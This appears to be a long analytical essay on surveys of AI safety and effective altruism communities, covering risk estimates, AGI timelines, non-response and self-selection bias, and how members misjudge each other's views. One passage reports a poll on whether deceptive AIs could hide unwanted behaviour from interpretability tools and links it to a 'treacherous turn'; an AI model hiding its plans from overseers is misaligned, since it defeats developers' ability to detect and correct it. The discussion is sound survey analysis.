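The survey's designers admitted some flaws. They regretted the label "Superintelligence", since Bostrom's book describes many scenarios. They had also meant their definition of an AI catastrophe to cover cases where humanity suffers from having too little AI, such as a nuclear war that a well-aligned AGI would have prevented, but they hadn't said so clearly and couldn't tell how many respondents had noticed. The biggest limitation is in the design, which didn't measure how worried respondents were. Someone who thinks AI has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe could give exactly the same answers as someone who thinks the chance is 90%.

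Bensinger did ask about that. His main questions were how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been

1. because humanity did too little technical AI safety research, and
2. because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted.

For the first question, he asked people to imagine the alternative as something like ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years before AGI arrived. The median answers to the two questions were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers covered almost the whole range. One person gave about 2% to both questions, and another gave 98% and 96%. A third gave 20% and 90%, because they thought preventing disaster would take technical research and a great deal else.

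The typical respondent was therefore far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky but gave an estimate well above Carlsmith's 5% from the same year. The comparison with Carlsmith is loose because he counted only catastrophes by 2070, and because a "drastically less" valuable future might still be good. One respondent pointed out this ambiguity and said he had split the difference between the two readings.

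In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first survey question. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations who called themselves technical or strategy researchers, 11 (58%) did. He attributed the error partly to changes in the field since 2017 and partly to overconfidence. He worked at one of the five organisations and still overestimated how far his colleagues agreed with him, which is a useful warning for anyone outside the community.

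Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the main employers in both samples, has since closed. The surveys are good evidence that by 2021 researchers at the community's central organisations already disagreed about how great the danger was and what form it would take, but they don't show what such people think today.

### What the missing replies could hide

The survey results may not show what most of the invited people thought at the time, because so many of them didn't answer. Suppose half of Bensinger's 44 respondents, or 22 people, hold some view. Its share among all 117 people invited could then be anywhere from 19% (22/117), if none of the 73 who didn't answer hold it, to 81% (95/117), if all of them do.

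In general, if a fraction *r* of the people invited reply, and a fraction *p* of those hold the view, its share of the whole group lies between

*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

The distance between these bounds is 1 − *r*, the fraction of people invited who didn't reply, so inviting more people narrows it only if the response rate rises. Clarke and colleagues got 75 replies from 135 people. If half of their respondents held a view, then between 28% and 72% of everyone they invited held it.

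The 69% who had lowered their probability of "Superintelligence" come to about 52 people, so the share among all 135 could be anywhere from 39% to 83%. The data therefore don't show whether most people in the field had moved away from that scenario. Clarke and colleagues also found that 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and those 72 people are a majority of the 135 whatever the others thought. But this is one of the less interesting results, since anyone who divides 100% among six options will give at least one of them 10% or less unless they spread it quite evenly.

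Medians can be even more sensitive to missing replies, because when fewer than half of the people invited respond, the others' answers could put the median anywhere. If the 73 people who didn't answer Bensinger's survey would all have said 0%, the median for the whole group would be 0%. His medians of 20% and 30% therefore describe only the 44 people who replied, and extending them to the other 73 requires an assumption about why those people didn't answer.

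It is implausible that all 73 nonrespondents would have said 0%. Bensinger looked for signs that his respondents were unusual and found few. MIRI staff were about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so his own colleagues were only slightly overrepresented. People who got the survey early in the month replied at about the same rate as people who got it late. These checks make the extreme cases less likely, but they don't show whether respondents and nonrespondents held different beliefs.

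*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that in earlier surveys of AI experts, the least speculative people might have thought the whole issue was stupid and thrown the survey away. This is less of a problem for Bensinger's survey, because everyone he wanted to reach already studied long-term AI topics. But they could see that the survey came from Bensinger, who was known to think the risk was high. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the EA Forum copy of his post, guessed that this was one of several small effects that together made his figures higher than other estimates. The others were noise and a tendency for people to give lower estimates when they publish under their own names.

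### The summit of February 2026

The summit organisers asked about existential risk, the arrival of AGI, and where the community should put its effort.

The survey defined AGI as AI that could feasibly automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy in full, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. The median year by which respondents gave AGI a 50% chance of existing was 2033, and the mean was 2034. Only 22% thought AGI was at least as likely as not to exist by 2030, but 73% thought so for 2035. Several respondents said they gave later dates because the definition includes the work of builders, barbers and waiters. One would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

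Half of the leaders' midpoint estimates for AGI fell between 2031 and 2036. This range only shows how closely the midpoints agree, and each leader's own uncertainty could be far wider. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195.

The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more, which pulled the mean above the median. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

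The question doesn't mention AI, so newspapers and critics should be careful about citing the 25% as a p(doom) for the field's leaders. One respondent said that most of his probability came from the side effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Others disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One didn't count a future run by AIs as long as human preferences still shaped it. Another put extinction below 10% but said that permanent disempowerment was quite likely and might not be bad.

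A researcher's estimates of the risk of AI takeover and of human extinction can differ widely. In the discussion of the results, one AI safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time, which implies about a 9% chance of extinction. His answer would therefore depend on whether he was asked about takeover or extinction.

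The organisers then listed several problems and asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to each "on the current margin". Answers ran from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". AI-enabled human takeover scored highest, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. "Better futures", which means trying to make the long-term future good as well as making sure there is one, scored +0.51.

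Misaligned AI takeover, the central fear of the founding texts, scored −0.14, which the organisers thought was perhaps their most surprising result. The score is only slightly below the midpoint. The average would have been the same if 51 people had chosen the midpoint and eight had chosen "less". Within that average, respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

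Respondents were also given a list of 14 fields and could choose up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and US-China relations ranked highest. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by about nine of the 58 people who answered (15%).

### Who was in the room, and what they had read

Readers of the published results raised several objections, and one of the organisers replied to some of them.

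One critic said the guest list heavily favoured a single cluster of opinion, people close to effective altruism and to two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this cluster represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organiser thought this selection was fair for an event about existential risk. Another critic objected that other groups also care about existential risk but think differently about it. He listed people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academics in machine learning, researchers who study AI as a social and political problem, and people at Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented.

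That exchange matters for the 25% median. Leaving out people around MIRI would probably lower it, and leaving out academics might raise it. We can't calculate non-response bounds for the summit because the organisers didn't publish how many people attended or how many refused to share their answers. The 43 people who wanted more work on human takeover were certain to be a majority only if the whole group had at most 85 members.

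The second critic thought a better test than the number of groups was whether the summit had invited the few strongest critics of the prevailing view in each group. He guessed that it would do moderately well on this. The number of guests bothered him more than the choice of guests, because he thought each group had only a few real thought leaders and any gathering this large would average their views with their followers'.

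The first critic also objected that organisers had told guests to read memos before the event, and that several widely read memos by high-status people argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. If guests read these memos before answering the survey, their answers would partly reflect the memos' influence. The organiser conceded that some people had answered after reading the memos, and that the agenda included talks on the subject. But soon after the launch, attendees' votes had determined which memos were most prominent, and many of those votes had gone to memos about this kind of risk. The organiser believed that many attendees had filled in the survey before reading much, but didn't have full data on this.

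This reply is weaker than it seems, because heavy votes for the memos show that attendees liked the argument, but not whether they already held the view before reading it. If the organisers still have the times at which people submitted the survey and opened the memos, they could compare early and late answers. Without that comparison, +0.78 is decent evidence of what this group thought in February 2026, but weak evidence of what its members would have said at home in December.

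The last objection was that respondents may have read "on the current margin" in different ways. Some may have imagined the community growing and voted for more of everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. The first critic thought this made the slight lean against misaligned takeover unsurprising, and the organiser's reply didn't address it.

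### Why someone can fear a danger and vote for less work on it

Even if the question were clear, a respondent could vote for less work on misaligned takeover and still believe in the risk, like the student who accepts *Superintelligence* but works on preventing coups.

If each doubling of the number of people working on a danger removes the same proportion of it, then the good that one extra person does is proportional to the size of the danger divided by the number of people already working on it. To use invented figures, a respondent might think that misaligned takeover has a 20% chance and human takeover 5%, and that 1,000 people work on the first and 50 on the second. By her estimates, an extra person does five times as much good working on human takeover (5/50 = 0.1) as on misaligned takeover (20/1,000 = 0.02), so she should work on human takeover.

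With a fixed workforce of 1,050, the best division matches the four-to-one ratio of the dangers, with 840 people working on misaligned takeover and 210 on human takeover. This respondent would tick "less" for misaligned takeover and "much more" for human takeover, even though she would think misaligned takeover four times as likely and want four fifths of the workforce on it.

One summit respondent said that all the issues were extremely important and that his answers mainly reflected which ones were neglected. Technical research may have ranked low for a similar reason, because respondents picked the fields that needed significantly more resources, and it may already have had a lot. The split by timelines is harder to explain. People who expect AGI soon may think there is too little time for anyone else to solve alignment, but the published results don't include a question that would test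 this.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 attendees of the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run effective altruism's core organisations. It asked what percentage of the movement's financial resources should go to each cause over the next five years. AI safety got the largest average share, 26.8%, ahead of global health at 15.7% and farm animal welfare at 14.7%. Individual answers for AI safety ranged from about 5% to 45%. Because the question was about total shares, the answers don't show whether respondents wanted AI safety to get more or less than it did at the time, and some of those who gave it the largest shares might have wanted it to get less.

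In the same survey, agreement that the movement should promote AI safety more than its other ideas fell by over one point on a seven-point scale between 2023 and 2024. Rethink Priorities noted that this could reflect a change in who was invited, since the organisers had chosen the 2024 attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions.

The summit produced no direct measure of belief in misaligned takeover. The 25% figure covers catastrophes of every kind, and the −0.14 figure is about where the next dollar or researcher should go. The organisers could have filled the gap by also asking for the probability of a misaligned takeover on its own.

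### From February to November

The summit answers are the most recent of the three sets, but they were out of date in at least one respect by the end of the year.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", regularly updates its forecasts, so readers can see how the same people's views change. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

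On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. An AI company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecast was a sharp change from August, when the team member who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, and so automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

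The main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

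The summit's 2033 isn't directly comparable with these dates, because its definition of AGI included manual work. One respondent would have subtracted one to three years for AGI that only had to do computer work. Applying that adjustment to the February median gives 2030 to 2032, which is still several years later than the November forecast. Some of that gap was there from the start, since the AI Futures Project is known for expecting AI to advance quickly. The shift in its members' forecasts between August and November is better evidence of how quickly such answers become outdated.

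Others had also expected too little. In October, Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. AI experts did better than professional-grade forecasters and the public, but they still expected slower progress than occurred.

Christiano expressed similar urgency about risk in November. He had by then joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, saying that the industry was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes the opening of his Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, where he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody, including the US president, can stop them. He put the chance at "something like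 a coin flip" if development continued at full speed, but hoped the real figure was lower because governments might step in.

A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies didn't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In February, the median summit respondent had given a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment of any kind by the end of the century.

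This is one OpenAI board member's opinion, and he doesn't present it as the community's. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen. He also admitted that few people shared his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. These remarks don't contradict his 2019 post, which allowed for a sudden takeover.

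Other widely read authors moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should get shorter but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and thought many of them were only now catching up with evidence that had been available for months. People who publish a dramatic change of mind attract more notice than people who stay where they were, so these statements can't show how far the typical summit guest has moved since February. To measure that, the organisers would have to ask the same 59 people the same questions again.

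## What ordinary participants say when surveyed

Ordinary participants, such as junior researchers, students, small donors and people who mostly read the forums, are harder to reach than core figures. Bensinger could ask a contact at most organisations to pass his survey on to the right colleagues, but nobody has contacts who can reach everyone who reads about AI risk in their spare time. Researchers usually post a link instead and let anyone who sees it answer.

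### When respondents choose themselves

An open link collects many answers with little effort, but the respondents select themselves. Bensinger could at least estimate how many people had received his survey. With an open link, nobody knows how many people saw the survey and didn't answer, so nobody can calculate how far the missing answers might move the result.

The people who answer these surveys tend to be the more enthusiastic participants. In the 2024 census of LessWrong users, 27% of respondents said that at least one of their posts had reached the site's front page. The volunteer who runs the census didn't believe the figure was true of users in general, and attributed it to the kind of person who takes the survey.

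A bigger sample doesn't correct for self-selection. If 35% of 1,850 respondents give some answer, the usual margin of error is about two percentage points, but that figure is valid only if the respondents are a random sample. If keen users are three times as likely as casual ones to click the survey link, they will be as overrepresented among a million respondents as among 1,850.

### The causes effective altruists put first

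Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, the biggest regular survey of this kind. It is open to anyone who broadly identifies with effective altruism or is involved with the movement "however loosely". The 2024 survey took about ten minutes, and one respondent won $1,000 to give to charity.

The survey's respondents partly overlap with the AI safety community, but many care mainly about malaria or battery hens. In 2022, 29% of respondents came to the survey through the EA Forum and 21% through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Of nearly 3,600 respondents, 27 came through LessWrong.

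In 2024 about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, on a five-point scale from none at all to "top priority". The table gives the results for five of the causes.

| Cause | Top priority | Near-top or top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
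| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

AI risk and global health tied for the highest average rating. The top-priority column adds up to 106%, so some people must have given more than one cause the highest rating. The 35% for AI therefore includes people who think it deserves as much priority as global health, and it would probably be lower if everyone had to pick a single cause.

AI's rise in the ratings is clearer than its lead over other causes. When the survey began tracking causes in 2015, global health was far ahead. Ratings of most causes then climbed until 2020, which Rethink Priorities partly links to the movement's growing wealth and to Covid. Many have fallen since. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary for Rethink Priorities, Ballan reports that only AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily since they joined the list. So a movement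 that began mainly concerned with poverty now rates AI as highly, but most of its members have not dropped poverty as a priority.

Respondents also divided the movement's resources between broad groups of causes, giving on average 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to helping people in the near term, 24.3% to helping animals in the near term and 10.0% to everything else. These averages add up to about 106%, so either some people's answers didn't sum to 100% or the averages come from slightly different sets of people. The figures still show a roughly even split between longtermist causes and near-term help for people, but small differences between them don't mean much.

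The split varies a lot with how involved respondents are in EA. Rethink Priorities asked them to rate their own engagement on a five-level scale and counted the top two levels as high.

| Average share of resources | High engagement | Low engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term help for people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Engagement predicted people's priorities better than age, gender, ethnicity, student status or the year they got involved. This makes self-selection a serious problem, because more engaged people are also more likely to take the survey.

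The published averages allow a rough estimate of its effect. If *h* is the proportion of highly engaged respondents, the overall longtermist share should be

38.9*h* + 29.7(1 − *h*) = 35.0,

which gives an *h* of about 0.58. The figures for near-term help for people give nearly the same answer. Now suppose that only 20% of all effective altruists are highly engaged, and that the people who skipped the survey resemble those who took it at the same level of engagement. The longtermist share would then be 31.5%, and the share for near-term help for people would rise to 42.6%. The roughly even split would become a clear lead for helping people now.

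The 20% figure is invented. Rethink Priorities says it can't correct for engagement in this way because nobody knows how many less engaged effective altruists there are. The survey is a better guide to committed members than to the movement as a whole, but committed members may be the more useful group for a study of the AI safety community.

### Whether they believe in longtermism

Respondents to the 2024 survey also rated how far they agreed that, for anyone trying to do good, the effects of our actions on the very distant future are "the most important consideration". This statement is close to the moral half of the sixth founding claim, which is that the value of the long-term future makes preventing an AI catastrophe the top priority.

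Members' answers on strong longtermism had two peaks, one for accepting it and one for rejecting it. The average fell between them, at neutral, though few members may have been neutral themselves. Average agreement was about a tenth of a point lower than in 2022, a tiny change on a five-point scale.

So the movement that supplied much of AI safety's money and people is divided over the moral theory that critics often treat as its foundation. But someone who thinks future people matter exactly as much as present ones could still disagree with the statement, perhaps because they doubt anyone can predict the effects of their actions a thousand years ahead.

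Many respondents must have had reasons other than longtermism for supporting AI work, because average agreement with the longtermist statement was neutral while about 70% rated AI as a near-top or top priority. If half of all respondents agreed with the statement, at least about 20% must have rated AI that highly without agreeing. If fewer than half agreed, that minimum would be higher.

However, people who agreed with the statement tended to rate AI higher, and the link was stronger for AI than for other existential risks. So longtermism is still relevant to members' priorities, even if Zabel is right that it has stopped being a crux.

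A reader of the results asked whether the survey classed AI risk as a longtermist cause, and if so why. The reader wrote that many effective altruists expect trouble from AI within ten years and can justify their worry without considering people born in the next century. A member of the survey team replied that the 2024 survey didn't classify individual causes. He accepted that some people might support AI work for near-term reasons, but offered evidence that longtermism mattered. People who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to longtermist causes as others did, and they were more likely to agree with the statement about the long-term future.

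The survey's data on resources are weak evidence that respondents hold longtermist views, because the option was labeled "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". A woman who expects AI to kill her in 2031 and never thinks about the distant future would still allocate money to that option, because it covers work on AI catastrophe.

The link with the statement itself is better evidence, since people can fear AI without endorsing longtermism. The team member called this link strong, but the published analysis calls it moderate. Longtermism may lead people to worry about AI, people who already worry about AI may pick up longtermism from their new colleagues, or both views may come from the same reading lists. One test of Zabel's claim would be how people who reject the statement rate AI. If most of them still call it a near-top priority, the community's concern can't depend on longtermism.

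Answers to the other statements suggest different reasons for rating AI highly. People who did so were also more comfortable with projects that have a low chance of success but would do enormous good if they succeeded, and less willing to defer to mainstream experts. That fits someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but so bad that it deserves attention anyway, and who isn't bothered that most professors disagree. Such a person would rate AI as a top priority while rejecting Yudkowsky's claim that disaster is nearly certain.

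None of these questions covered how likely a catastrophe was, or whether respondents accepted instrumental convergence or any other step in the case for misaligned takeover. The EA Survey shows that ordinary effective altruists want a lot of resources to go to AI risk, but it shows much less about what they think the risk is.

### What LessWrong users expect

LessWrong's users are closer to Yudkowsky's writing, and a volunteer runs an unofficial census of them most winters. The most recent census with published results is from December 2024. LessWrong's *Surveys*, a list of such projects, includes the call for the 2025 census but not its results.

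The 2024 census got 279 responses, half as many as the year before and far fewer than the 3,083 in 2016. Most respondents knew the founding texts. About 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and only about 10% had never looked at them.

When asked whether they considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, 24% of census respondents said yes, 29% chose "sorta" and 47% said no. The census is therefore not a poll of the AI safety community, since it also includes many programmers who like essays about clear thinking but don't consider themselves part of that community.

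Two of the questions come close to the founding claims:

- **When will the singularity happen?** This usually means the point at which AI makes technological change too fast for people to follow. The median answer was 2040, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2032 to 2060.
- **How likely is a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100?** The median was 30%, and the middle half ran from 10% to about 65%.

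The catastrophe question covers nuclear war, pandemics and everything else, so a respondent's estimate for AI alone can't be higher than the number given. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everybody well before 2100. A typical respondent who had read hundreds of his essays therefore gave his conclusion a probability of 30% at most. The comparison works less well for people who expect AI to take over and leave most humans alive, because the question's definition of catastrophe excludes that outcome.

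The median is close to the 25% that guests at the 2026 summit gave, but this may be a coincidence, since the summit's organisers asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The census question was also flawed, because it originally asked how likely humanity was *not* to reach 2100 *without* such a catastrophe. One respondent asked for a version with fewer negatives. The published result is labelled "fixed", but some people may have answered the wrong way round.

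The 2023 census had 558 respondents and included more questions about AI and related ideas. The median respondent expected AI to do the intellectual work of human experts by 2030. When respondents rated how strongly they identified as longtermists on a scale from 1 to 7, 43% chose a number above the midpoint and 35% chose one below it. The answers had a single peak just above the middle, unlike those in the EA Survey. This may be because people find it easier to call themselves somewhat longtermist than to somewhat agree that the far future matters most.

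Respondents in 2023 also rated how good it had been for the world that LessWrong had become so heavy in AI alignment content, and the average was 6.7 out of 10. When they named the best and worst things about the site, "AI content" was a common answer to both questions.

These results are old for a subject on which forecasters changed their minds within months in 2026. They do show that by the end of 2024, reading Yudkowsky did not mean sharing his confidence in doom, at least among the few hundred respondents.

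### A panel, a public vote and a sponsor

Brazilek and colleagues published more recent polls on narrower claims in July 2026. They ran the polls for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. A panel of 14 researchers privately rated 14 statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Visitors to the EA Forum then voted on the same statements and one more, casting 1,444 votes in total, or about 96 per statement.

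The two groups disagreed most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale, such as a future in which people or AIs create enormous numbers of digital minds that live in misery. Both groups rated the statement that an extra bit of work on s-risks from AI matters more than an extra bit on existential risks. Forum voters leaned against it, averaging −1.2, and the panel leaned in favour, at +1.2.

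It is tempting to conclude that experts favour s-risk work and the public doesn't. But the panel was small and its members disagreed sharply, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If they were a random sample of some larger group of researchers, the 95% confidence interval for that group's average would be

1.2 ± 2.16 × 3.2/√14 = 1.2 ± 1.85,

or from about −0.65 to 3.05. (The multiplier is 2.16 instead of the usual 1.96 because the sample is so small.) The wider group could easily lean slightly the other way.

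We can be more confident about the gap between the panel and the public. If 73 forum users voted on this statement, as they did on another one about s-risks, and their votes were as spread out as on the most divisive statement in the public poll, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 0.4 to 4.4. On these assumptions, the panel leaned further towards s-risk work than the public did, though we can't say whether researchers like them are for or against it on balance.

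That still depends on the panel being a random sample, but CaML chose the members by name. They include Oscar Horta of the group Animal Ethics, Max Taylor of Animal Charity Evaluators, the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who works on the moral status of animals and AI systems, and Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering, which studies s-risks. CaML acknowledges that its panel probably cares more about s-risks and non-human welfare than alignment researchers in general. A few enthusiasts could have decided the result, since if four members had voted +5, the other ten would have averaged about −0.3.

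The panel is better thought of as 14 people whose opinions CaML wanted to hear than as a sample of the community's core figures. Scott Alexander is a core figure by any definition, but none of the 14 listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIRI or Coefficient Giving as an affiliation, and several work mainly on animals.

The groups also differed on whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model. Among forum voters, 84% agreed. The panel averaged +0.4 with a standard deviation of 2.6, which gives an interval from about −1.1 to 1.9. One panellist thought models would evade the tools only under strong training pressure or if they had a lot of control over how their successors were trained, and another expected an arms race.

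This bears on Bostrom's treacherous turn, since an AI can't hide a planned attack if developers can read the plan inside it. Most forum voters think a deceptive AI could keep its plan hidden. But someone can agree with the statement and still think AIs will hardly ever be deceptive, so the 84% who agreed isn't the share who expect a treacherous turn.

Both groups were pessimistic about progress on s-risks. Only 3 of 73 forum voters agreed that the research was on track, and none strongly. Several comments from respondents suggested that nobody really knew what being on track would look like.

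CaML has an interest in some of the answers, which matters most in its choice of questions. The extra statement for forum voters was that compassion should be among the characteristics that alignment promotes, alongside helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It got the most agreement, at 89%, but few people would vote against compassion when it is listed with other virtues and they give up nothing by supporting it. Asking whether a company should accept a less helpful model in return for one that cares about insects would be a much harder test. CaML takes the 89% as broad support for the kind of values it wants AI to have, but agreement with this statement is not enough to establish that.

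CaML also reported that Forum voters were split on whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, and acknowledged that this challenged its own case. Some of the split may come from the word "neglected". People who agreed tended to compare the attention animals get with how much they suffer, while people who disagreed compared it with the attention most of society gives them.

The two groups also answered slightly different surveys. CaML added clarifications after the panel gave feedback, so forum voters saw explanations that the panel hadn't. One forum user declined to take part because his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on definitions, and another changed a vote after learning what the organisers meant. CaML recruited the public with an open link, so the forum results have the same self-selection problem as the EA Survey and come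 from far fewer people.

### Why the more engaged care more about AI

Moss and Schmiess found in the 2020 survey that support for longtermist causes, which include AI risk, rose with engagement. The 2022 *EA Survey* found the same after controlling for age, gender and ethnicity. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* casts some doubt on this, since it reports lukewarm views of longtermism in a sample made up almost entirely of highly engaged people.

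If the pattern is real, one explanation is that people join because they want to fight malaria, then become convinced by the arguments about AI after years of reading and talking about it. This would count in favour of the arguments, or at least show that they can persuade people who study them.

The other explanation is that people who aren't convinced leave. Suppose 1,000 people join, and 300 of them already think AI matters most. A few years later, half of those 300 are highly engaged, but only a fifth of the other 700 are. The highly engaged group then has 150 people who put AI first and 140 who don't. That is 52%, compared with 30% of everyone who joined, even though nobody has changed their mind.

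The same thing can happen without anyone leaving in protest. A newcomer who worries about AI may find more jobs, fellowships and meetings than one who worries about mental health, and so become highly engaged while the other only keeps reading the newsletter.

There is some direct evidence that people have been leaving the movement. Rethink Priorities surveyed the community after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and the movement lost one of its largest donors. By the winter of 2023–24, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, 39% of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year, and the complaints included too much emphasis on AI and existential risk. These results don't show that the people who complained about AI were the ones who became less engaged. People who had left completely were also unlikely to take the survey.

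About 40% fewer people answered the EA Survey in 2024 than in 2022. Departures alone could in principle have raised the share who called AI a top priority by as much as 14 percentage points. In that extreme case, nobody new joined and nobody who dropped out had called AI a top priority, so the 35% who did so in 2024 would be the same people who had made up 21% of respondents in 2022 (0.35 × 0.6). The real effect was surely smaller, because some AI enthusiasts must have dropped out too, and a person who skips a survey hasn't necessarily left the movement.

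There is less evidence than one might expect that the movement persuades people to prioritise AI. If people came to prioritise AI simply by spending time in the movement, those who joined earlier should give more to longtermist causes. In the 2024 data, the year people got involved made no substantial difference to how they divided resources once the analysis controlled for engagement. But if time in the movement makes people more engaged, and engagement then changes their views, controlling for engagement would hide that effect.

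The *EA Survey 2019 Series* included a question about whether respondents had switched causes, and a 2023 supplement asked whether they would have got involved if EA had supported different causes. The answers depend on people remembering or imagining what they used to think. The surveys also miss people who tried EA, disliked its focus on AI and left.

Settling the matter takes panel data, meaning repeated answers from the same people. Suppose two surveys ask for a rating of AI from 1 to 5. Between them, a fraction *d* of the original respondents leave, and newcomers make up a fraction *j* of the second group. The change in the average rating is then exactly

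(*S*₂ − *S*₁) + *d*(*S*₁ − *L*₁) + *j*(*N*₂ − *S*₂).

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the average ratings of people who stayed, in the first and second surveys, *L*₁ is the leavers' average in the first survey, and *N*₂ is the newcomers' average in the second. The terms measure changes of mind, departures and recruitment.

In an invented example, the people who stay move from an average of 3.8 to 3.9. Those who leave, 40% of the original group, had averaged 3.2, and newcomers, 20% of the second group, average 3.8. Changes of mind raise the overall average by 0.10, departures raise it by 0.24, and recruitment lowers it by 0.02. Departures therefore account for three quarters of the total rise of 0.32.

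To explain the gap between more and less engaged members, researchers would have to follow newcomers from the start and record their engagement and their view of AI each year. If persuasion explains the gap, people's ratings of AI should rise after they become more engaged. If departures explain it, newcomers with low ratings should be more likely to leave, while the ratings of those who stay should hardly change. Both could contribute. The researchers would also have to keep contacting people who had lost interest, which is expensive and would probably annoy them.

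Some of this data already exists. Rethink Priorities can match answers across surveys when people log in with the same account or give an email address, and it has offered to use this to check whether a shift in members' politics came from people changing their views or from people leaving. The same comparison could be made for views on AI without a new survey. The LessWrong census also has an optional key that lets the organiser recognise returning respondents, but the latest results include only 279 responses, so probably very few people could be followed for several years.

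## What members think other members believe

Members of the AI safety community can be wrong about what other members believe, so an outsider who asks only one of them may get the community's views wrong. Bensinger, for example, overestimated how many of his colleagues would put the risk above 10%. To check for such errors, some surveys ask respondents for their own view and for a predicted belief, meaning what they think the rest of the community believes.

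### Two ways to misjudge a group

Social psychologists have studied such mistakes for about a century. They call it pluralistic ignorance when most people in a group privately hold one view but wrongly think the others hold another. Dale Miller's review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes one of the earliest cases, which Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport published in 1931. Most white fraternity members at an American college said privately that they didn't object to admitting students from racial minorities. But they thought most other members did object, and they kept voting to exclude those students.

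People also tend to think a choice is more common if they would make it themselves, which is called the false-consensus effect. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to imagine that a supermarket had filmed them praising the shop and wanted to use the film in an advertisement. The 53 who said they would sign a release guessed that 76% of their peers would too, while the 27 who would refuse guessed 57%. The effect was larger when the researchers asked other students to actually walk around campus wearing a sandwich board with "Repent" or "Eat at Joe's" on it. Those who agreed thought 62% of students would do the same, while those who refused thought 33% would agree.

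The students in the supermarket study were still about right on average. Weighting the average guesses of signers and refusers by group size gives 69%, and 66% said they would sign. So there was a false-consensus effect without pluralistic ignorance. In Miller's review, pluralistic ignorance is a gap between a group's actual average and its average guess, while false consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their guesses. A group can show both. If every student had guessed 20 points lower, signers would still have guessed higher than refusers, but the average guess would have been 49%, well below the actual 66%.

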